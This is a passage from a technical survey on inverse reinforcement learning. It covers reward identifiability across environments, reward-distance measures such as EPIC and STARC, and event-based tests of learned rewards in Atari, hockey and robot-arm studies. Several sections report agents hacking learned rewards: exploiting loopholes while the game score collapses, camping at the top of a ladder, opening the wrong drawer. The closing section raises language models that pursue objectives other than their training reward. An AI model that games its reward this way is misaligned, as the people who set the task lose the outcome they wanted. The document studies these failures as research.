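Combining two kinds of evidence about a reward helps when each rules out possible rewards that the other does not. But most kinds leave similar ambiguities when they all come from one environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting evidence from several.

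### Watching in more than one environment

Cao and colleagues considered two experts with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. In an extreme case, one expert has a discount factor of zero, so her choices in B depend only on the immediate rewards there. Under the three rewards in the table above, she enters the goal 90%, 99.999% and 0.1% of the time, so an observer who watches both her and the patient expert can tell which reward is right.

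In less extreme cases, the observer writes the formula for each of the two experts. Both formulas must give the same reward, so there is one equation for each state and action. The unknowns are each state's value to each expert. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 equations in 200 unknowns, but some of the equations may be redundant.

Cao and colleagues proved that if the two problems differ enough, at most one reward fits both experts, apart from an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. The observer can't identify the reward if each environment has a non-trivial potential such that the two change the reward in exactly the same way.

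Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. They put the equations' coefficients into a matrix and calculate its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than twice the number of states. The missing equation corresponds to the constant, which doesn't affect behaviour if play never ends.

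They tested the condition on 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and every problem had the required rank of 35. They also used a 100-cell grid where some of the agent's moves went in a random direction. Observing one expert who acted with 20% randomness and another who acted with 40% was enough to recover the reward, as was observing two experts with different discount factors and the same level of randomness.

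Real data make this harder. If the two environments are very similar, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward. To allow for errors in the transition probabilities, Rolland and colleagues require the matrix to be further from losing rank as the size of those errors, the number of actions or the discount factor increases.

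The two experts must also have the same reward for each state and action, and a change of environment can break this assumption. In the game with swapped buttons, a player who wants to enter the goal gets a reward of 1 for pressing "forward" in B before the swap and 0 afterwards. The observer would have to define the reward over moves between squares instead.

### What no number of experts can reveal

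Some rewards can't be identified however many experts the observer watches. Suppose the ghost in the maze game wanders at random, regardless of what the player does, and the player gets a bonus whenever the ghost is in the left-hand corridor. She can't influence when she gets the bonus, so it doesn't affect her behaviour. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is never identifiable if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. The weather, the stock market and a countdown clock often change this way.

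Such a bonus matters for explaining what the player wants, but an apprentice may not need to know about it. Rolland and colleagues showed that every reward that fits the observed experts also produces the best policy in a new environment exactly when watching another expert there would teach the observer nothing more about the reward.

One experiment used a grid with 400 states, where a random wind pushed the agent around. Each expert acted under a different distribution of wind. Experts beyond the fourth added no information about the reward, which remained unidentifiable. Even so, an agent trained on the recovered reward acted optimally under a new distribution of wind.

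Another test used a standard economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest, in which productivity varies independently of the firm's decisions. Identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but the rank was 552. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour in a much more volatile economy. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), they could identify the weights exactly.

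### Letting the observer choose the tasks

An observer who can design the tasks can learn much more. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) considered a person whose underlying reward, such as a driver's concern for pedestrians, is the same in every task. Each task adds a known reward of its own, such as one for parking the car. The underlying reward depends only on the state.

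Their method finds each square's reward by binary search. In each square, the person can either stay forever or move permanently to a reference square, which has a reward of zero. The observer adds a chosen amount to the square's own reward for staying. The total is at least zero if the person stays and at most zero if she leaves. The observer adjusts the amount and repeats the experiment, halving the range of possible rewards each time. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations are enough to find the reward of every square to within 0.001, because each demonstration covers all the squares at once.

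This also determines the scale of the reward, because the observer knows the size of the payments. However, few observers have this much control over the people they study. The person also has to choose optimally and treat the observer's payments as interchangeable with her own reward.

Amin and colleagues also analysed what happens when the observer can't choose the tasks. An assistant proposes a policy for each new task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal is worse by more than a tolerance ε. The assistant tracks the region of reward functions that are still possible and bases its proposals on the one at the centre. Each correction rules out every reward function on one side of a plane through the centre. The number of corrections is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown reward values.

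This guarantee doesn't mean the assistant eventually learns the reward. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration from then on without making another mistake or learning anything more about what the person wants.

### Assuming something about the reward

The observer can also narrow the possibilities by restricting which rewards to consider. The adversarial method with the disabled ant did this by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. The original theorem was imprecise about what it required of the available actions, so Cao and colleagues clarified when this assumption works. In environments without randomness, two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state. The reward in such environments is identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states.

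A game that alternates between day and night fails this condition, because the player can never choose between a day state and a night state. With γ = 0.9, the observer could add 9 to the reward of every day state and subtract 10 from every night state. Each bonus then cancels the discounted penalty that follows, so the player's behaviour does not change.

Behaviour can also refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. If two buttons have exactly the same effect but a player consistently presses one more than the other, no reward that ignores actions can explain the difference.

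Cao and colleagues also considered games that end after a known number of steps. On the last step, the player's only future reward is a final one, which the observer knows. Her choices therefore reveal the immediate rewards, much like those of the player with a discount factor of zero. If the reward doesn't change over time and the possible paths are varied enough, the observer can recover it up to a constant.

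Rewards that do change over time are harder to identify. For example, an animal might explore, then look for water, then go home. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the reward that changes the fewest times while still fitting the behaviour. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the recordings and extends each period for as long as a single reward can explain it.

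They tested it in a 5 × 5 grid over 50 time steps, with a reward that changed five times. In the last column, 1 means that the periods were exactly right and 0 means that they were no better than chance:

| Number of recordings | Changes found | Agreement with the true periods |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

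This is a lot of data for 25 squares. With fewer recordings, the algorithm can't distinguish a real change from noise, so it produces an explanation that is too simple.

Shehab and colleagues also looked for rewards that combine as few features as possible, without specifying the features in advance. This low-rank assumption means that if the rewards for each time step are the columns of a table, the whole table can be built from a few basic columns. The resulting reward worked almost as well as the true one when they added barriers or sticky squares to the grid. With the barriers, two earlier IRL methods predicted the expert's new behaviour less well than reusing the old policy did. But the true reward in this experiment consisted of two features, one for home and one for water, so it fit the assumption better than the reward of an animal with many small preferences would.

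Economists often restrict the reward differently, by fixing the reward of one action at zero in every state. In the three-square game, setting the reward for staying to zero leaves exactly one reward that fits the expert who goes forward nine times in ten. It is 2.20 for going forward from A and 22.92 for going forward from B. But the data would fit equally well if staying were worth −3.30 and entering the goal −10.11. The normalisation picks one of the rewards that fit, without providing evidence that it is the true one. Amin and colleagues also set one reward to zero, in the reference square, but this is harmless because their experiments have already determined everything except an added constant.

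### Games with an opponent

When two players compete, the value of an action also depends on what the other player does. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They assumed the players are in a quantal response equilibrium, where each is Boltzmann-rational given how the other actually plays.

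Behaviour can reveal very little in such games. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time, and they would do the same if nothing were at stake. The game has nine possible results, each with an unknown payoff, but the two players' frequencies supply only four independent numbers. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs are a linear function of known features, and give conditions under which the observer can identify the weights. Their algorithm returns a confidence set of all the plausible rewards instead of a single one. It works for single-round games and for games with many states.

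### Comparing two rewards with EPIC

In a controlled experiment, researchers know the true reward and want to measure how close the learned one is. They can't subtract one from the other, since two equivalent rewards may look completely different. Training an agent on each reward and comparing the agents' behaviour is slow, and the result also depends on how well the agents were trained.

In 2021, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It has three steps:

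1. Convert each reward R into a standard form that removes potential shaping:

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random and independently. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a sample of moves.

Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes the terms inside the average by the opposite amount, so the standard form stays the same. The correlation then ignores differences in scale and added constants. A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent on the sampled moves, 1 means they are exact opposites, and unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.

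The table shows the first step applied to the three-square game, with each square weighted equally in the average. The shaped reward is the one that hid the goal.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from A to B | 0 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| Forward from B to G | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −0.10 | −0.23 |

The two rewards now match, and entering the goal stands out again.

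To get this result, the calculation needed rewards for moves that can't happen, such as a leap from A straight to G. The original reward gives this leap 1 because it counts as entering the goal. Suppose a learned reward matches the original on all four possible moves but gives the leap −2. The EPIC distance over the possible moves is then 0.57, even though no agent would behave differently under the two rewards. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because their training data contains no impossible moves and they may give those moves any reward.

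### DARD, sparse data and STARC

Wulfe and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 with DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. It replaces most of the random next states in the formula with states that could come next, so it needs a model of the transition probabilities. One term still pairs a possible successor of one state with a possible successor of another, and a transition between the two may be impossible. But they are usually close together, so the learned reward is more likely to be sensible for that pair.

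Both distances also need a broad sample of moves. If the recordings contain only a few moves from each state, the averages for different states come from different sets of next states, and the shaping no longer cancels. In 2025, Nyanhongo and colleagues proposed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, which adds terms to the standard form so that the errors from missing moves tend to cancel as well.

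In 2023, Skalse and other researchers introduced STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between reward functions in a known environment. STARC first converts each reward to a standard form. In one version, this form is the advantage of each action under a fixed policy, such as choosing at random, which removes shaping and differences in how an action's reward is divided among its possible results. STARC then divides each standard form by its size, and the distance is half the length of the difference between the two scaled forms.

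"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" proves that the STARC distance between a learned reward and the true one limits how much harm the learned reward can do. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The regret is the return they lose under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. In a given environment, the largest possible regret is at most a fixed multiple of the STARC distance, so a small distance guarantees that no such replacement does much harm. The largest possible regret is also at least another fixed multiple of the distance, so a large distance guarantees that some replacement would do much harm.

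Gleave and colleagues had also proved an upper limit on the regret from training on a reward that is close to the true one in EPIC distance. But a large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee high regret. In the impossible leap example, the distance between the two rewards was 0.57, even though training on one in place of the other can't cause any regret.

STARC's guarantee applies only to the environment in which someone calculates the distance. The table shows the standard forms before and after the two buttons in B swap their effects:

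| Action | Before the swap, both rewards | After the swap, 1 for entering G | After the swap, reward by button |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forward" in A | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| "Stay" in A | −0.074 | −0.074 | −0.074 |
| "Forward" in B | 0.091 | −0.091 | 0.009 |
| "Stay" in B | −0.091 | 0.091 | −0.009 |

The distance between the two rewards is 0 before the swap and 0.48 afterwards. EPIC would have shown a difference from the start, because it also compares the rewards on moves that the first environment doesn't allow. EPIC is therefore more suitable for a reward that has to work in many environments, as long as the reward's values for unfamiliar moves are meaningful.

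### Does a closer reward train a better agent?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), released in October by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, includes a test of the intuitive idea that a learned reward closer to the true one should produce a better agent. In the methods it examines, a language model writes a reward as code, an agent trains on it, and the language model revises the code using the results. Each task comes with a reference reward, which the language model has no access to.

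The researchers ran four such methods on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and four other simulated control tasks, ten times each, with five rounds per run. For each round, they measured the EPIC distance between that round's best reward and the reference reward, using 1,024 moves from an agent already good at the task.

| | Robot arm | Other control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance of the written rewards | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
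| EPIC distance of random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Correlation between distance and rank by benchmark score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The written rewards were much closer to the reference than random ones, but their distance from it barely predicted how well the agents did. On individual tasks, the correlation was as large as 0.4 in either direction. Revising the rewards didn't generally bring them closer to the reference. Of the 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten.

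This is good evidence that EPIC distance is a poor way to choose between rewards that are all fairly close to the reference. The distance may still help to tell good rewards from bad ones, because the study compared only the best reward from each round, and leaving out the worst candidates tends to weaken a correlation. Random rewards were much further from the reference, and nobody would expect them to train good agents.

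EPIC also ignores potential shaping by design, though shaping can greatly affect how quickly an agent learns. The robot-arm agents trained for only a million steps on each reward. Two rewards at a distance of 0 have the same best policy, but an agent may find it within those steps with only one of them. When a language model revises a reward to give more useful feedback during the task, the agent can therefore improve without the distance changing.

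The reference reward is not necessarily the right standard either. For the robot arm, it is a hand-written reward for reaching, grasping and placing, while the benchmark score is the share of attempts that succeed. A reward could become less like the hand-written one and still raise the success rate. In a separate part of the study, simulated humanoid agents earned high reference rewards for walking and crawling without recognisably doing either. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A hand-scripted policy that hopped backwards earned about as much.

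Finally, the sampled moves came from a competent agent, so the distance barely measures how the rewards differ in places where only a bad agent would go. Two rewards can match along the successful route and still differ at a loophole far from it.

The correlation matters less for IRL, because the written rewards were meant to train agents, not to explain anyone's behaviour. Someone who wants to know an agent's real objective cares about the distance itself, even if a less accurate reward would train a better agent. The greater difficulty is that EPIC, DARD and STARC all require a reference reward to compare with, and nobody has one for a person, an animal or a trained language model.

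## Testing a learned reward against critical game events, 2018 onwards

Without a reference reward, researchers usually check a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching the agent play. If the agent plays well, the reward is at least useful for training, but bad play is hard to interpret because the fault may lie with the reward or with the reinforcement learning, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. This is why nobody could tell which of the two made the cars crash in Enduro.

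Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, list four possible causes of a low score when an agent learns from people's comparisons. The reward network may fit the comparisons badly, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, people may make comparisons carelessly, or they may want something other than a high score.

Training an agent is slow and tests only the behaviour that the reward ranks highest. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) therefore measures how similarly the learned and true rewards rank a varied set of recordings, without training an agent. But this again requires the true reward.

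### Training a second agent

In most experiments, researchers evaluate the agent that trained alongside the reward. The reward changes as that agent improves, so the agent never has to learn the task from the final version alone. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the final reward and trained new agents on it from scratch.

One of their tests used a simulated running robot and 2,000 comparisons, which a program answered according to the true reward. They varied how much the first agent practised between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps. With more practice, the first agent ran better, but the new agents ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons came to consist almost entirely of good running, so the reward network learned little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

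Another test used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned points for staying in the inner one. The first agents rarely left it, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes gave high rewards there for no reason. Some new agents did much better than the first ones, but almost as many scored close to zero. Averaging five reward networks reduced these false rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first one. The change hardly affected the first agents, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem.

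These failures are better evidence against a reward than an ordinary bad score, because the same learning algorithm had already succeeded on the task. They are not conclusive, since a correct reward can still be hard to learn from at the start. McKinney and colleagues also used simple tasks, and in a smaller grid, extra practice did not harm the new agents.

Ibarz and colleagues had run a similar check on nine Atari games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on a frozen learned reward did much worse than the original agents. The agents trained on the frozen reward found loopholes that raised it while the game score collapsed. Continued feedback during training could correct this.

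How long the new agent trains can matter too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting faulty rewards. New agents trained on the corrected rewards performed almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, performance fell when the agent trained for much longer than it had during the repair.

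### What an event can show

Games allow a more direct check, because their rules make some moments important whatever an algorithm has inferred, such as a goal, a lost life or the end of a level. If the maze player is trying to survive, being caught by the ghost must be worse for her than a narrow escape. A learned reward that treats the two alike is wrong, unless potential shaping has moved the penalty elsewhere. An observer who knows only a few facts about the objective can check this without training an agent. T-REX learned a reward for Pong that favoured long rallies, and checking the reward at each point won or lost might reveal this kind of error.

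If a learned reward fails this test, that is evidence against the inferred objective, but passing only rules out some of the alternatives. Suppose the learned reward drops sharply whenever the ghost catches the player. This rules out the theory that she cares only about coins, but three explanations still pass the test. She may fear dying, she may just hate walking back from the entrance after each death, or the reward network may be reacting to the flashing animation that follows a collision.

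Researchers have also checked hand-written rewards directly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes eight simple sanity checks, applies them to 19 publications on self-driving cars, and identifies several common design problems.

The following procedure for learned rewards combines steps from several studies, none of which uses all of them:

1. List the events, and how the reward should respond to each, before looking at the learned reward. Include near misses and steps on the way to a goal.
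2. Keep the labels of these events out of the training data, and hide anything on the screen that gives them away.
3. Compare the learned reward at each event with the reward at similar but ordinary moments. Check its sign, size and timing.
4. Alter or remove the event, leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and see whether the reward changes as it should.
5. Allow for potential shaping.
6. Freeze the reward, train a new agent from scratch and count how often each event occurs in its play.

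For step 2, Ibarz and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle and did not tell the agent when it lost a life or finished a game. They also found that agents can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early or too late, even if its total over a long stretch of play is about right.

### Goals in ice hockey

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports*, Luo, Schulte and Poupart (2020) applied IRL to 4,534,017 events recorded in 1,202 games of a National Hockey League season. They wanted to measure how much each player's actions contribute, which is difficult using goals alone because most actions are far in time from any goal.

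Their states recorded the goal difference, the period, whether either team was short of players, which team was acting and which of six regions of the rink the play was in. They treated each team as one agent. To infer the home team's reward, they estimated the away team's policy from the data and made it part of the environment. They then swapped the teams to infer the away team's reward.

Plain maximum entropy IRL failed to learn the importance of goals, mainly because goals are so rare. Because the method matches how often each kind of state occurs, an event that makes up a tiny share of play has little influence. Since the team with more goals wins, this counts as a failed event test. Luo, Schulte and Poupart responded by adding a term for goals. Their method maximises

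log-likelihood of the recorded play + λ exp(−‖r − r_goal‖²/2)

where r is the learned reward and r_goal is 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. The second term is largest when the two rewards agree, and λ, which they set to 1, controls its weight. The table shows how well the best policy for each reward matches real play. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Reward | Negative log-likelihood of real play | Distance between simulated and real sequences |
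|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 185.0 | 13.37 |
| Plain IRL | 53.9 | 9.71 |
| IRL with a term for goals | 49.5 | 7.77 |

The plain IRL reward did not capture the main objective of the sport, but it matched play far better than a reward for goals alone. Adding goals to the IRL reward brought a much smaller improvement. As with Shah and colleagues' simulated demonstrators, a reward could fit behaviour well and still be a poor one.

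Luo, Schulte and Poupart ranked players by the total advantage of their actions over the season. Two earlier methods based only on goals had favoured attackers. One put no defensive players in the top 50, and the other put in a single defenceman. The combined reward put in 32 defencemen. This removes the bias towards attackers, but nobody knows the right number, and 32 could reflect a bias in the other direction, since a team usually has three forwards and two defencemen on the ice.

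The new rankings also correlated more strongly with most standard statistics than the earlier ones did. For attackers, the correlation with season points was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for plain IRL. The difference is so small that this check, too, can hardly detect whether a reward has missed the importance of goals. Some of the agreement may also come from playing time, because the scores are season totals. Among defensive players, the scores correlated most strongly with games played, at 0.96. Luo, Schulte and Poupart chose not to correct for time on the ice because better players get more of it.

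Once a method includes a term for goals, a high reward at goals no longer shows that the method inferred anything. A new test would have to use events that the term doesn't cover, such as penalties.

### A reward for the goal's disappearance

Michaud and colleagues studied what reward networks respond to. Rather than using IRL, they trained networks to predict the true reward from recordings of expert play, which should be easier. They then made heat maps showing which parts of an image affected the output most, and edited images to test their guesses.

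In a small grid world, the agent earned 1 for moving onto a goal block, which hid the block from view. The network predicted this reward accurately in normal play. But the heat maps showed that it relied almost entirely on the image after the move, although the true rule also uses the image before it to locate the goal. The researchers guessed that the network gave 1 whenever no goal block was visible. Their edited images supported this:

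| Edited scene | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent reaches one of two goal blocks | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Agent reaches a goal block while many others remain | 1 | Negative |

Comparing goals with ordinary moments, as in step 3, would not have revealed this, because in normal play the block disappears only when the agent stands on it. The network's output was therefore correct at every goal, and only altering the scene separated the two explanations.

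The mistake did little harm in one new environment, a version with two goal blocks. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else. These values are wrong, but reaching a goal still gets the highest one, and an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the game contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, the agent would seek out that object and get no true reward.

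In the Atari game Breakout, the network responded mainly to the position of the ball, which is sensible, but in Seaquest it responded mainly to the score display. The displayed score changes at the same moment as the reward in Seaquest but one step later in Breakout, so the Seaquest network could predict the reward by detecting changed pixels, without learning anything about the game. When the researchers hid the score, the Breakout network's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became much noisier.

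They also trained agents on these rewards for 10 million steps:

| Game | Score during agent's training | Result with true reward | Result with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 |

With the score hidden, the Breakout network still gave the right rewards at the right times, but its agent reached only 35% of the result obtained with the true reward. The Seaquest agent reached 58% even though its reward network had lost its main cue, so judging the two learned rewards by these percentages would favour the worse one.

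### Deaths, easy hits and the top of a ladder

Ibarz and colleagues checked learned rewards against true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. When a program answered the preference comparisons according to the game score, the two rewards generally agreed well, especially over the longer stretches. When people answered, the rewards did not agree in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

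Much of this comes from how people judged particular events. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person comparing clips marked deaths as bad, although the game deducts no points for them, and the trained agent became passive. In Breakout and Pong, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. People also made mistakes in 5–10% of their answers, and these mistakes did the most damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

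A learned penalty for dying is an error if the reward is supposed to match the game score, but it may accurately reflect what the judge wanted. Whoever lists the critical events therefore has to decide whether to test the reward against the score or against the judge's preferences.

Checking a learned reward against game events can also support it, as in Enduro. The reward network fitted the comparisons badly, with a loss more than four times the lowest possible. This was mostly because the score rises continuously, so clips that look alike often differ by a point. But the network learned to penalise crashes, and the agent played well.

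The agents' behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge led Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) to a more general analysis in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. To finish the level, the player has to get past a ladder and pick up a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The learned reward was high at the top because a person watching expects the key to come next. The agent could collect that reward indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

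Marklund and colleagues reduce the problem to three states, which correspond roughly to waiting, the ladder and the key. Suppose waiting earns 0, the ladder −1 and the key 20. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds one time in 15. On the ladder, it can stay or move to the key, and from the key it returns to waiting. A full cycle takes 15 + 1 + 1 = 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step.

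Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives 2 for the ladder. A full cycle earns 22 in 17 steps, or about 1.3 per step, but staying on the ladder earns 2 per step. So the agent stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any learned reward above 1.25 for the ladder has the same effect.

This learned reward is exactly right at the key, so a test there misses its mistake, which shows up only at the ladder. The list of events therefore needs to include steps on the way to a goal.

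Marklund and colleagues also show how the mistake can arise. If people compare single moves and consider how promising the next state is, the standard method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward. If they compare longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value. A reward equal to the value is added again at every step, whereas potential shaping subtracts its bonus when the agent leaves a state.

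The problem is worst when the agent can't often return to high-reward states but can linger in promising states that give little reward. Marklund and colleagues' proof that the result can be severe covers only their three-state example, and they leave more complex environments to future work.

### The wrong drawer

A robot experiment from October 2026 includes most of the steps in the procedure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that scores videos of robots against a written instruction. Before this training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

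| Reward used in training | Change in successes (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True completion of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Someone who checked only the success rate would have approved of Robometer. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32 because most attempts achieved very little. Opening the right drawer therefore scored well above a typical attempt but barely above opening the wrong one, so the ordinary moments in step 3 need to resemble the event.

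The scores can also be used to predict how training will change the policy. If training maximises reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the original, the best new policy multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds that of the attempts it competes with. Here wrong-drawer failures average 0.61 and the attempts they compete with average 0.32, so these failures become more common. The rule was right in all nine of the researchers' main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

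The last row of the table comes from altering the event. After each simulated attempt, the researchers returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its starting position, made a new video and scored that instead. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell to 0.19, while successes still scored 0.61. Making a new video without moving anything back did not solve the problem. On a physical robot, with 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 24.2% of trials after ordinary Robometer training and 10.8% after training with the altered videos.

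This repair works because the instruction names the object that matters. An observer inferring an unknown objective has no such instruction, but can still use altered scenes to find out which objects affect a learned reward.

### Planted strategies

Researchers can also give agents a known aim and see whether IRL recovers it. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, simulated 36 battles in which the computer-controlled players on one side had orders to assault, flank or fall back. They inferred a reward from each battle and trained a classifier to identify the strategy, testing it each time on a battle left out of its training.

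The classifier was right 72% of the time when it used the inferred rewards and 61% when it used a summary of the behaviour itself. Across 36 battles, that is 26 correct answers against 22, so the advantage may be due to chance. Some errors came from battles where the two sides started very close together and many players died before they could carry out their orders.

The test also concerns strategies rather than final goals. Falling back can be a way of winning, so a reward that identifies it may assign value to a means as if it were an end, like the reward for standing on the ladder.

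### When a correct reward reads zero at the goal

Potential shaping is the main reason a good reward can fail an event test. For example, the shaped reward in the three-square game gave 0 for entering the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* considers whether learning rewards of this kind explains why the standard method for learning from comparisons works well in practice, even though it describes people's judgements poorly. A zero at the goal is therefore not enough reason to reject a reward as a guide to behaviour.

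One solution is to compare two ways of continuing from the same moment by adding up the discounted learned reward for each until play ends. Shaping doesn't affect the difference between the two totals. From square B, going straight to the goal earns 1 under the original reward, and waiting one step first earns 0.9. Under the shaped reward, the totals are 0 and −0.1. The difference is 0.1 in both cases. Comparing only the next step can mislead, because some potentials give waiting a higher reward on that step. For a lost life, the observer would have to play to the end of the game from both the collision and the narrow escape.

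Another solution is to remove the shaping before looking at the reward. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for the potential that makes a reward as simple as possible. One of their measures of simplicity is the average size of the reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. In a 10 × 10 grid with a single goal, they disguised the true reward with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials. Their method recovered something close to the original each time.

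Preprocessing helped less with learned rewards. A reward learned from comparisons still looked noisy afterwards, although the goal tended to stand out a little more. A reward learned by AIRL differed even more from the true reward, and no potential shaping could remove the difference. Jenner and Gleave conclude that these learned rewards contain real errors, not just shaping.

But the simplest version of a reward doesn't always show the goal. In the three-square game, the sizes of the rewards for the four possible moves add up to 1 in the original version and 0.19 in the version that hides the goal, so picking the version with the smaller total would be a mistake. The standard form used by EPIC shows the goal in this game, but it depends on the learned reward for moves that can't happen.

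### Players with other aims

The event test assumes that the observer knows what matters to the player. That assumption is safer for a program trained on the score than for a person. In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) studied three years of records from over 70,000 players of World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game. They defined five possible motives and used IRL to find the weights that best explained where players went next. Advancement through the game's levels received 40% of the weight, relationships 21%, teamwork 16%, escapism 12% and competition 10%.

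With these weights, the model predicted 56.5% of the players' moves, compared with 45.9% when it assumed that players cared only about advancement. This is reasonable evidence that many players have other aims, but the method can't discover a motive that the researchers didn't define. It also struggles to tell unusual aims from poor play. Wang and colleagues mention players who spend hundreds of hours on solo quests without advancing quickly. These players may enjoy the quests or may not know a faster way to advance. If they enjoy the quests, a test that treats gaining a level as the critical event would reject an accurate reward.

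*Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a smaller experiment in which two experts played a web game where every target was worth one point. The rewards inferred from their play reflected their strategies and preferences. When the researchers changed the points for each target to match an inferred reward, other people later played better. A test that required every target to have the same reward would have rejected a useful training aid. The researchers prefer to think of these rewards as information about behaviour, because it isn't clear that they represent what the experts found rewarding.

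### Too few events

Rare events make the test less reliable. Suppose the maze player loses only three lives, and the observer matches each death with a narrow escape. Even if the learned reward is unrelated to survival, it has a one in eight chance of being lower for every death than for the matching escape. With ten deaths, the chance is about one in a thousand.

The size of a reward is harder to learn than its sign. Ibarz and colleagues explain that a judge gives the same answer when comparing rewards of 10 and 11 as when comparing 10 and 100. To learn the difference, the network needs other comparisons that link the two cases. In games where points are rare, many pairs of clips contain no points, so the judge has no reason to prefer either clip.

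A skilled player may never lose a life, leaving no deaths in the recordings on which to test the learned reward. The observer can create deaths by editing images, but a network's output may be arbitrary for scenes unlike its training data, as it was in the outer room of the two-room grid. Recordings of weaker players would include real deaths, but those players' mistakes would also make it harder to infer what they want.

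## Recovering the objectives of trained language models, 2024 onwards

Since 2024, researchers have tried to find out what training made a language model pursue by treating the model as the observed agent and its answers as the demonstrations. Developers usually know what reward they used in training, but the model may have learned to pursue something else. For example, a reward for polite answers might produce a model that is considerate or one that merely avoids a list of rude words. A chatbot's transcripts contain no outcomes, such as points scored in a game, that researchers could use to check a learned reward.

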